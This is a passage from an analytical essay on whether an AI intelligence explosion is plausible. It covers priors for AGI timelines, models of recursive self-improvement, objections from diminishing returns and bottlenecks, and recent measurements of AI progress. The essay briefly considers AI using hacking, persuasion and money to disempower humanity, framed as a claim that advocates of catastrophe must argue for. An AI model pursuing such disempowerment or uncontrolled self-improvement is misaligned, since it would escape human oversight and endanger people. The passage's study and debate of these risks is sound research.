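He starts from a rule that Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Assume that each year has the same unknown chance p of success, and that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is the average of (1 − p)^n over all these values, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next year fails too, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). So:

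P(success next year, after n failures) = 1/(n + 2)

After 64 years without AGI, Laplace's rule puts the chance of AGI in the next year at 1/66. The chance of no AGI in the next 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is then about 20%.

Davidson considers the rule's early probabilities much too high. Before any failures, it gives a 1/2 chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within the first ten years, or 99% if each month counts as an attempt instead of each year. Hardly any ambitious research project succeeds in its first year, and a sensible prior ought to reflect that. MacAskill has a similar complaint about a prior that Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, suggested for the most influential people in history. That prior would have predicted that those people had very probably lived already.

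Davidson repairs the rule by changing what it takes for granted. Laplace's formula works as if one had seen two imaginary attempts before the real ones began, one of them a success. Suppose instead that there were v imaginary successes in vN imaginary attempts. The chance of success in the first year is then v/(vN), or 1/N, and after n real failures it is:

P(success next year) = v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v)

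Davidson's preferred value for v is 1, and his central estimate for the chance of AGI in the first year is 1 in 300. After the 64 years without AGI from 1956 to 2020, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of 16 more years without AGI is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 16/379, or about 4%.

The 64 years of failure make little difference to this result. In 1956, the same rule would have given about a 5% chance of success within the first 16 years. Skeptics make a fair point when they say that people have tried and failed to build AGI for decades, but it only lowers the estimate from 5% to 4%. The estimate is low mainly because Davidson thought success in any one year was unlikely even before counting those failures.

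He takes the 1 in 300 from further reference classes. One is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to develop, and his eleven examples took a median of 75 years. Since only finished projects have a completion time, such a list probably makes ambitious goals look easier than they are. Another class is technologies that transformed work and society. His final range is 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, but he calls all the arguments for it fairly weak and says one could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

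The answer also depends on what counts as an attempt. Research effort and computing power have both grown fast, so if attempts mean increases in either of them, more attempts fall within the 16 years. Davidson's results for AGI by 2036 are:

| What counts as an attempt | Low first-year chance | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A percentage increase in total research work | 2% | 8% | 15% |
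| A percentage increase in the computing power behind the largest systems | 2% | 15% | 22% |

For his central estimate he gives each row a weight of 30% and reserves 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built. After adjusting for the failures so far, he gets an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Less generous inputs give 1% by 2036 and 5% by 2100, while more generous inputs give 18% and 35%. He says he chose the weights by intuition.

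Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) describes the underlying model as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, which are yes-or-no attempts like coin tosses. Real research differs because a project may need to finish several steps in order before it has any chance of success. Davidson tested models with such steps. They gave much lower probabilities in the early years, but after a few decades their probabilities were within a factor of two of his original model's, because someone who doesn't know how many steps remain can't rule out that only one does. A more serious limitation is that the model leaves out all evidence about how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving, which Davidson says some people will regard as the most important evidence. The model is a reasonable prior for others to update, but it would be a mistake to use it as a forecast.

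Moving from these priors to Karnofsky's forecasts takes only modest evidence. He put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Davidson's figures for AGI by the same years are 8%, 13% and 20%. The likelihood ratios needed to get from Davidson's figures to Karnofsky's are about 1.3, 7 and 8, far below the 180 to 430 that the comparison with other centuries required.

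But all of this is about human-level AI, and the singularity hypothesis also requires a rapid takeoff afterwards. Someone who accepts Davidson's 20% by 2100 should have a prior of about 2% for both together if they think a rapid takeoff would follow in one case out of ten, or 10% if they think it would follow in half of all cases. Davidson's model doesn't estimate how likely a rapid takeoff would be once human-level AI exists.

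### Other periods of economic growth

A rapid takeoff also seems improbable because the world doesn't usually change that fast. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for over 200 years, whereas Karnofsky thinks transformative AI might mean growth of 100% a year or more. If such growth were coming soon, one might expect growth to be speeding up already, but in the richest countries it isn't. He says this makes him especially skeptical of forecasts for the years before 2036.

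Davidson replies that 200 years of steady growth is a short period, and that growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years. He cites David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which extrapolates from the whole record and projects explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. A second report by Davidson, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which would double the economy in under three years. After weighing the long acceleration against the two steady centuries, Davidson concludes that both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible.

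Roodman wants people to read his projection loosely, because his model can't fully account for anything as large and sudden as the industrial revolution. The projection also depends on there being a single curve to extend, but economists disagree about whether the record shows one long acceleration or several separate periods, each with faster growth than the last.

The 1960 population model by von Foerster and his colleagues is a good test of this kind of curve. Their formula was:

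population in year t = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula's denominator reaches zero on 13 November 2026, making the predicted population infinite. The formula did well for a long time. It gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were about 4 billion, and 6.9 billion for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion. But it gives 27 billion for 2020, more than three times the real population, and well over a trillion by October 2026.

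A hyperbola can fit past data, predict the next three decades fairly well and then fail completely, because most of the growth on a hyperbolic curve comes at the very end, where there are no data yet. A good fit to the first part of the curve is therefore weak evidence about the part that matters for a takeoff.

However, the failure had a specific cause. As people became richer, they had fewer children, so more wealth stopped producing more people. Roodman mentions that Davidson sees the same problem for economic acceleration unless robots can replace workers. Karnofsky thinks technology could restore the old feedback, in which case the last 200 years would be a "blip". That may be right, but it is an argument about what AI can do, so it counts as AI-specific evidence and can't raise the prior. The record of growth alone mainly shows that neither side can assume the pattern of the last two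 centuries must continue.

### Earlier predictions about AI

Skeptics often say that enthusiasts have been predicting human-level AI for decades and have always been wrong. Good's predicted date of 1978 is one example. Karnofsky disputes how often this happened, citing the Open Philanthropy history *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* It puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and finds that people commonly exaggerate even the hype of those years. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the earlier excess. The excitement of the early 1980s seems to have been mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks. On this account, there was only one wave of overconfident predictions about human-level AI, rather than the many that skeptics tend to see.

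The history is useful but calls for some caution. Karnofsky ran the organisation that produced it, and he says in *AI Timelines* that it had no external review, unlike both of Davidson's reports. Its author is also unsure whether the critics of the time would have persuaded him, although he guesses that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus would have.

A long record of failed predictions, however many waves it spans, is a reason to discount the next confident forecast but not to lower the prior. It is good evidence that people predict human-level AI just as readily when it is far off as when it is near. If they do, their predictions have a likelihood ratio of 1, and nobody should update on them in either direction. The only other thing the failures show is that human-level AI hadn't arrived by the predicted dates. Davidson's rule already counts those years, so a skeptic who lowers Davidson's 8%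 because of the failed predictions is counting them twice.

Karnofsky also considers the wider reference class of everyone who has ever said that their own cause has enormous stakes. Most of these people must have been wrong. He objects that anyone who dismisses every such claim unless the evidence is overwhelming would dismiss a true one too, and that somebody has to live in the most important century. This is a good objection to refusing to listen at all, but not to starting with a low prior. A low prior will sometimes mislead people who live in unusual times, but it will be correct for most of the claims they hear.

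### Multiplying the steps

Nielsen describes three steps that lead from human-level AI through rapid self-improvement to a transformed world. He bases the probability range for each step on the view that people tend to be overconfident, rather than on a reference class. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. He therefore rejects both 1% and 99% as probabilities for human-level AI, and adds that civilisation has at least a few percent chance of suffering a major regression within the century.

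One commenter worried that this would let in any story people know little about, such as teacups in the sky. Nielsen answered that we can be very confident that no teapot orbits Saturn, because few spacecraft have gone there and their engineers would have noticed the extra weight. That answer works for teapots because it uses actual knowledge. Someone without such knowledge has a reason to avoid extreme probabilities, but ignorance doesn't determine which probabilities are extreme, so it doesn't explain why they should start at 10% rather than 1%.

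Davidson's estimate of 20% by 2100 can replace Nielsen's guessed range for the first factor, human-level AI. If Nielsen's widest ranges for the other two steps stay the same, the product runs from 0.4% (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2) to about 16% (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9). Most of the remaining spread comes from the second step, rapid self-improvement, for which the reference classes provide little evidence.

### What the choice of class does to the burden

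An advocate claims only that a rapid takeoff is likely enough to take seriously. If that means a credence of 10%, the evidence each prior requires is:

| Comparison | What the prior is about | Prior | Likelihood ratio needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All future people (MacAskill) | We are among the million most influential people | 1 in 100 million | 11 million |
| Other centuries (Karnofsky) | This century launches a galaxy-wide civilisation | 1 in 1,000 | 111 |
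| Attempts so far (Davidson) | AGI by 2036 | 8% | 1.3 |
| Attempts so far (Davidson) | AGI by 2100 | 20% | None |
| Davidson's 20% with Nielsen's later steps | Human-level AI, rapid self-improvement and a transformed world | 0.4% to 16% | 28 at the low end, none at the high end |

Only the last row is about a takeoff. The first two are about stronger claims than the singularity hypothesis, and Davidson's are about a weaker one. The product in the last row is therefore the most relevant of the five priors, even though two of its three factors are guesses. It suggests that a rapid takeoff this century starts out improbable, but not so improbable that only miraculous evidence could make it credible.

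People who can't decide between reference classes should average the priors, weighted by how much they trust each class, and the average will depend mostly on the highest ones. Suppose a skeptic is 90% sure that the right prior for a takeoff is one in a hundred million, and gives the other 10% to a class with a prior of 5%. The overall prior is then about 0.5%, which is 500,000 times the figure the skeptic favors. To keep it below 1 in 100,000, the skeptic would have to give the second class less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the right one. Few people could defend that much confidence in a choice of reference class.

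Calling a takeoff "extraordinary" without naming a reference class therefore doesn't specify whether the advocate needs a likelihood ratio of 30 or of 10 million. A skeptic can also have reasons for a low prior that don't involve counting centuries, as Thorstad does when he points to the kind of growth the hypothesis requires, but then those reasons have to justify the low prior. An advocate who calls a takeoff "ordinary" because the field of AI is young has a similar problem. The field's youth makes human-level AI fairly probable this century, but the advocate still has to argue that an explosion would follow.

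## The argument that the growth claim is unsupported, and the replies

Thorstad doubts that human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, because the singularity hypothesis requires machine intelligence to keep growing exponentially or faster through several factors of ten. He gives four reasons to expect slower growth, then argues that the two leading philosophical defences of the hypothesis, by Chalmers and Bostrom, are too weak to outweigh these reasons.

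He also lists the hypothesis's low prior as a separate reason for doubt. But something has to make the prior low, and the obvious candidates are his other four reasons. A reader who lowers their credence because the claim is extraordinary, and again for each of those four reasons, is counting the same evidence twice.

### Four reasons to expect slower growth

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each catch takes longer than the last. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies got more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet crop yields grew 15% more slowly, so each dollar bought only about half as much growth. In semiconductors, the number of transistors on a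 chip kept doubling about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. But research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept up the pace only by using far more labour and capital.

He expects AI researchers to have the same trouble, because good ideas yet to be found are scarce no matter who is looking for them. He grants that people slow down partly because they have to master a growing body of knowledge, which machines are good at. But he thinks even a mild decline in productivity would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

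However, self-improving AI would also supply more research effort, so the question is whether effort grows faster than difficulty. In semiconductors, doubling every two years for 43 years multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, while research effort rose eighteen-fold. That is about 21.5 doublings of transistors for 4.2 doublings of effort, or roughly five to one. If each doubling of transistors had also doubled research effort, effort would have grown much faster than it needed to for chips to keep improving at that pace. Falling research productivity, even by a factor of eighteen, therefore doesn't rule out accelerating growth. Transistors don't do research, though, so this isn't evidence that a chip explosion was ever possible.

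Thorstad's next reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the last tenth, the whole process will never run more than ten times faster. Improving AI may involve slow steps such as mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and any one of them could limit the overall speed. This is a good reason to doubt that research could become thousands of times faster, but not that it could become ten times faster, which would fit a decade of progress into a year.

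Thorstad's argument from physical limits draws on what has happened to Moore's law. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly makes chips overheat, and a new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars. Hardware growth therefore has to slow, but we can't tell from the size of a transistor whether it will slow before or after machines far surpass people. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists several places where an explosion might stop, including the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks and gaps in the training data. An explosion might also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Neither Ord nor Thorstad estimates how likely an early stop is.

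Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites a review by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence lags this far behind hardware, exponential growth in intelligence would need hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

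The chess result depends on the scale used to measure playing strength. Ord points out that a chess player's Elo rating is the logarithm of the player's strength. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year is improving linearly by its rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow by 78% a year, which is exponential growth. Ord doesn't think either description is clearly right. His point weakens Thorstad's argument, but it doesn't help advocates much, because Thorstad can fairly ask them which scale their own predictions use.

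### Chalmers and the example of Turing

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, discusses Good's idea that each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. This can continue only if each gain in intelligence brings a large enough gain in the ability to design the next machine. He therefore proposes the "proportionality thesis", that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its predecessor, its successor should then be at least 10% more intelligent again.

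Thorstad attacks the evidence for this thesis, which is one comparison. Chalmers writes that a relatively small difference in design ability separated Alan Turing from an average human, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Skeptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall later. Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of switching between intelligence and design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Limiting the argument to design ability doesn't save it, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

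The objection succeeds because early computing would have looked much the same whether returns were going to hold up for a century or collapse after a few decades, so the example has a likelihood ratio close to 1. This is an undercutting objection, which removes support for a claim without showing that the claim is false.

The word "always" also makes the thesis stronger than an advocate needs. At 10% per round, a thousandfold gain takes 73 rounds, and it doesn't matter if proportionality fails after that. But a small early decline can prevent a gain that large. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is 2% smaller than the one before (10%, 9.8%, 9.6% and so on), the machines never become more than about 130 times better than the first. Thorstad has this kind of slow decline in mind, and one example from the 1930s and 1940s can't rule it out.

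Chalmers later described his article as arguing that people should take the possibility of a singularity seriously. That conclusion needs much less support than the proportionality thesis does, and Thorstad's criticism of the thesis doesn't refute it.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* is more detailed. As Thorstad sets it out, the speed of progress depends on two quantities:

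rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. An intelligence explosion follows if optimization power is high and recalcitrance stays low for long enough.

Bostrom suggests several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. If the first human-level AI is a computer simulation of a human brain, engineers could quickly find ways to simplify it. They could also train a system on more material, such as the whole Library of Congress, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no sign that they would be large or lasting enough for an explosion, and Bostrom concedes that the returns from improving brain simulations might soon diminish. Bostrom also suggests that a single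 clever insight might produce superintelligence, or that a system might become good enough at general reasoning to work out its own improvements. Thorstad says these suggestions do little more than restate the hypothesis. He is right, because Bostrom needs to show that such things are likely, not just possible.

The main dispute is about the mathematics. Suppose the system does most of the design work, so that optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. With constant recalcitrance, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so a system twice as intelligent needs half as much effort to gain another unit of intelligence.

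He defends this by supposing that the system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he considers roughly in line with the record of hardware and software. If capacity doubles at regular intervals, a system with twice the capacity gains twice as many units of capacity a month. If effort stays the same, each unit then takes half as much effort.

Thorstad rejects both parts of this. He says that doubling transistors doesn't double intelligence, and that the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteen-fold instead of staying constant. He concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware has been rising and that the recalcitrance of intelligence has been rising even faster.

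His point about effort is weaker than he thinks. The effort per doubling rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, but Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort per unit of added intelligence. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. If transistor counts were a measure of intelligence, recalcitrance would have fallen roughly as 1/I^0.8 instead of 1/I, and Bostrom's model would still produce hyperbolic growth.

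Thorstad's point about intelligence is the one that undermines Bostrom's growth claim. If each doubling of hardware adds the same amount of intelligence, as the linear improvements in chess ratings might suggest, then each equal gain in intelligence took more effort than the last. In that case recalcitrance rose, and the model produces no explosion. Bostrom's historical figures measure machines' capacity, not their intelligence, so they can't show whether recalcitrance rose. His growth claim is therefore unsupported, as Thorstad says, but Thorstad's own conclusion that recalcitrance is rising depends on a choice of scale that he hasn't defended either.

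### A weaker hypothesis

In *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini replies to the skeptics with Tom Davidson, who produced the estimates of when AGI might arrive. They separate a strong version of the hypothesis, which relies on the growth assumptions that Thorstad attacks, from a weak version, which requires only a period of rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety but has much better arguments for it and faces less serious objections.

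Thorstad's four reasons are much weaker objections to the weak version. Suppose AI makes research ten times faster for a year, and then progress slows because ideas run out (diminishing returns) or the remaining steps are hard to automate (a bottleneck). Thorstad predicts these obstacles, but AI would still have made ten years of progress in one. An advocate of the weak version only has to show that research could speed up considerably for a while, not that growth will continue through many factors of ten.

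The weak version carries a lighter burden of proof but supports a more modest conclusion. Evidence for it shouldn't count as evidence for everything Good or Bostrom predicted.

It is also less clear that the weak version is nearly as worrying. Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe without a singularity has more to explain. If powerful AI emerges more slowly, rival projects have time to compete with the leader and people have time to react. If its abilities are more ordinary, such as hacking, persuasion and earning money, the person predicting catastrophe has to explain in detail how AI would use them to destroy or permanently disempower humanity. These are good points against a claim of human extinction, but a government could still have a lot to worry about if AI made ten years' worth of progress before the government could pass a law.

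Later work has moved toward this middle position. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk about the philosophical criticism, calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites Thorstad for the view that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, and adds that friction usually bends such growth into an S-shaped curve well before it approaches infinity. It also says that self-improvement could significantly speed up AI progress, and could in principle make it faster than exponential.

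### How self-improvement can outrun harder research

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong version, using a mathematical model of when growth would accelerate. Models of this kind come from the economist Charles Jones, who wanted to explain economic growth in a world where ideas get harder to find. Ord gives the central equation as:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work it can do with a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as software improves, so the equation already includes Thorstad's fishing problem.

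If AI does all the research, the labour available is the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Replacing L with C × A and holding C fixed gives:

dA/dt = k · A^(1+λ−β)

Growth is faster than exponential if the exponent is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β. The returns parameter r, which is λ divided by β, is the number of times AI software doubles in capability for each doubling of research effort. If r is above 1, a doubling of effort produces more than one doubling of software, which supplies more than one doubling of effort for the next round, and self-improvement speeds up. If r is below 1, each round produces less than the last and progress slows.

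If research difficulty, β, is fixed at 1, the exponent is simply r. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, and a thousandfold gain takes ten doublings:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain, in initial doubling times | If the first doubling takes 3 months | If the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 | 5 years | 20 years |
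| 1.0 | 1 | 10 | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 17 months | 5.8 years |

At r = 1.2, the model reaches infinity after about 7.7 initial doubling times, whereas at r = 0.8 it never does. But whether a takeoff is rapid depends at least as much on how long the first doubling takes. If the first doubling took one month, software would improve a thousandfold in 20 months even at r = 0.8. Showing that r is below 1 therefore establishes that growth will slow over time, but doesn't rule out a rapid takeoff.

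The value of r also makes little difference to how long small gains take. An eightfold improvement takes 2.6 initial doubling times at r = 1.2 and 3.5 at r = 0.8. The weak version of the hypothesis can therefore hold even if r is somewhat below 1, but a thousandfold gain depends heavily on r, and a millionfold gain even more so.

These gains are all in efficiency. A thousandfold gain in A lets the same chips do a thousand times as much AI work, for example by running a thousand times as many AI researchers, but it doesn't make any of those researchers a thousand times more intelligent. Ord describes the model as a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also spend its research time on becoming more intelligent. That seems right, but advocates of the strong version still have to say how much intelligence the extra labour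 would add, which the model doesn't estimate.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* does this for several kinds of software, including computer chess, but notes that detailed records of software progress are rare. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* presents estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the uncertainty is very large and the estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. The measurements of research effort and software progress are also very imperfect.

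One of the 90% confidence intervals that Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use runs from 0.82 to 2.42. With β fixed at 1, a thousandfold gain would take about 19 initial doubling times at the bottom of this interval and 1.6 at the top. Because the result is so sensitive, an error of half a percentage point in a growth rate can matter a good deal, and nobody has measured the effort behind AI software that precisely.

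Data like these are about as probable if r is slightly below 1 as if it is slightly above, so they do little to distinguish the two cases. An advocate who starts from a low prior can't become confident from them alone. They are enough to answer a skeptic who says an explosion can't happen because ideas get harder to find, since every one of these estimates already includes that increasing difficulty.

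### Copies of one researcher

The estimates of r come from human research, and AI labour may not add up in the same way. A reader of the draft objected that each new human researcher brings different ideas, training and experience, while a new copy of an AI brings none of these. Letting a chatbot think twice as long doesn't make its answers twice as good, and asking five copies for research ideas may not produce five times as many useful ones.

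Kirk-Giannini replied with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher at a leading AI company. The company could make many copies of Ava or hire the same number of other people. The copies would start out identical, but they could work on different projects, retrain and develop new ideas. The hiring pool is also limited, so later hires will be less able, whereas the thousandth Ava is as good as the first. The reader accepted this for a few copies but thought a company made up entirely of Avas would share all her blind spots.

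Both of them could be right, at different scales. Sending a second Ava to a different project could well be as useful as hiring someone else, but the ten-thousandth is more likely to repeat a mistake that all the others have made. Suppose that in the model r is 1.2 for human researchers, but doubling the number of AI copies is worth only 0.7 of a doubling in human researchers. The effective r is then 0.7 × 1.2, or 0.84, and progress slows down instead of speeding up. The same happens whenever doubling the copies is worth less than about 0.83 of a human doubling, because the effective r is then below the threshold of 1.

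The Ava example makes it plausible that copies are useful, but it doesn't measure how quickly their value declines. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume by default that it doesn't decline at all, and because estimates of r are so close to 1, their argument depends heavily on that assumption.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to run. In the model above, labour is the only limit on research. If progress also depends on experiments, a company that expands to a million AI researchers without adding chips may find that most of the researchers are waiting for results.

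Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, extra labour can't fully make up for a shortage of chips, so research speed has a ceiling however much labour is added. One set of estimates for labour and capital in the wider economy runs from 0.45 to 0.87. If labour and computing power contribute equally to begin with, a standard production formula puts the ceiling at about 1.8 times the original speed for an elasticity of 0.45, and about 100 times for 0.87. A speedup of 1.8 times would hardly count as a takeoff, while a hundredfold speedup would fit a century of research at the original speed into a year.

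AI research may not resemble the wider economy, though. More efficient software lets a fixed number of chips run more experiments. This doesn't help if the experiments have to be as large as the biggest AI systems, and they may have to be, because some ideas that work in small systems fail in large ones. Good researchers may also learn more from each experiment, but they need some results before they can choose the right experiments.

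The historical estimates of r may also be too optimistic for this reason. Companies were adding chips as well as researchers in the years the data cover, and larger machines may have allowed improvements that nobody could have found on the old ones. If so, some of the progress attributed to researchers was due to the chips, and r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing.

Thorstad's bottleneck objection is therefore serious, but how much it rules out depends on a number that nobody has measured well for AI research. The objection is much stronger against a thousandfold speed-up than against a tenfold one, which is another reason the weak version is easier to defend.

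### The time each round takes

A model with a smooth curve leaves out the fact that improvement comes in rounds. Someone has to design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He proves that capability can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough, however large the gain in each round. If rounds have a minimum length, only finitely many fit into a year, and each adds only a finite amount.

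Ord thinks each round of improvement very likely has a minimum length. Developing a successor to today's chip-making machines can take decades, and improving the main training process takes months. AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from that to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. He suggests that progress might speed up while automation shortens the rounds, then settle into fast exponential growth once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

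For example, suppose the first doubling takes a year, r is 1.2 and each generation is twice as efficient as the last. In the smooth model, software improves a thousandfold in about 70 months, and the next thousandfold gain takes 17 more. If every generation takes at least six months, the first thousandfold gain takes 76 months and the next takes 60. A minimum generation time can therefore rule out the runaway growth at the end of Bostrom's curve while still allowing a very large change before it.

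Ord's result is a good reason to think the most extreme takeoffs less likely, but it doesn't refute the singularity hypothesis, which never depended on infinite capability. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would not reach infinity at any finite date, though an economist might mistake its growth for hyperbolic. The measure would still be about 310 times higher after a year.

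## What observations would count as strong evidence, and which have been made

An observation is strong evidence for a takeoff only if it would be surprising without one. Fast AI progress alone is not strong evidence, because most people would expect it anyway if companies keep buying chips and hiring researchers. Better evidence would show that AI is speeding up its own improvement and would continue to do so without extra people or chips.

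### Three explanations of fast progress

People who agree that AI is improving quickly can disagree about why. One explanation is steady progress, in which companies keep adding people and chips, and AI improves at a roughly constant percentage rate. Another is assisted progress, in which AI makes researchers faster, but the boost is limited and progress would slow if companies stopped adding people and chips.

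The singularity hypothesis requires self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for the case where AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power.

| | Steady progress | Assisted progress | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of research work | May rise, with little effect on the pace | Rises | Rises |
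| Pace of progress as that share rises | Roughly constant | Rises, then levels off | Keeps rising |
| Pace if companies stop adding people and chips | Falls | Falls after a temporary boost | Keeps rising |
| Help that each better model gives to research | Small | Too small to sustain the acceleration, or shrinking | Enough to produce a still faster improvement |

While people do most of the research, all three explanations predict similar results. Their predictions differ most clearly for a case nobody has observed, in which companies stop adding people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that the staff of leading AI companies has been growing two- to threefold a year.

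### What fast progress does to a skeptic's credence

Suppose that a few years ago a skeptic put the probability of slow progress at 60%, steady progress at 25%, assisted progress at 10% and self-sustaining acceleration at 5%. Suppose also that progress as fast as has occurred since then had a 5% chance of happening if the slow-progress forecast was right, and an 80% chance under each of the other forecasts. By Bayes' rule, the skeptic should now put slow progress at about 9%, steady progress at 57%, assisted progress at 23% and self-sustaining acceleration at 11%.

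The skeptic's credence in self-sustaining acceleration has more than doubled. Replying that fast progress is not an explosion doesn't remove the need to update, because the skeptic used to think even fast progress was unlikely. But most of the 51 percentage points that slow progress lost went to steady progress. Even if the evidence had ruled out slow progress completely, self-sustaining acceleration would have reached only 12.5%. Someone who never expected slow progress has almost no reason to update.

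How much a skeptic should update depends on what they predicted. Someone who dismissed a takeoff because they thought AI would never do useful research was wrong about that. Fast progress up to human level does little to weaken Thorstad's argument, which is about the growth that is supposed to follow.

### Task lengths and capability scores

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. At the faster rate the horizon grows about 17-fold in a year, and at the slower rate less than fourfold.

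An intelligence explosion would shorten doubling times, but AI's help to its developers is very unlikely to have caused the speed-up that began in 2024. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, estimates of how much AI helped engineers were still not conclusively above zero in February 2025, and an influential study that year found a negative effect. A change in training methods is a more plausible cause. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models that make their own attempts at problems and learn from whether those attempts succeed.

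METR's later results are harder to interpret. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. That was about the most METR could measure without new tasks, and METR considers higher values unreliable. The measurements therefore become unreliable just as AI starts to do a large share of the research, which is when the three explanations begin to differ.

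Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen at a roughly steady 15 points a year. The speed-up has the same timing problem as METR's. The steady pace since then is more informative, because it has hardly changed even though AI's part in AI research has grown enormously since 2024.

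The scores so far count against a large speed-up, but not against a small one. If AI had doubled the pace for six months, the best score would be about 7 points above the trend, which would be easy to see. A 20% speed-up would add only 1.5 points, close to the one-point difference between two successive Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A new model also mostly reflects research from months earlier, because training runs can take three months or more. And if research is getting harder, as Thorstad argues, AI's help may be part of what keeps the pace steady.

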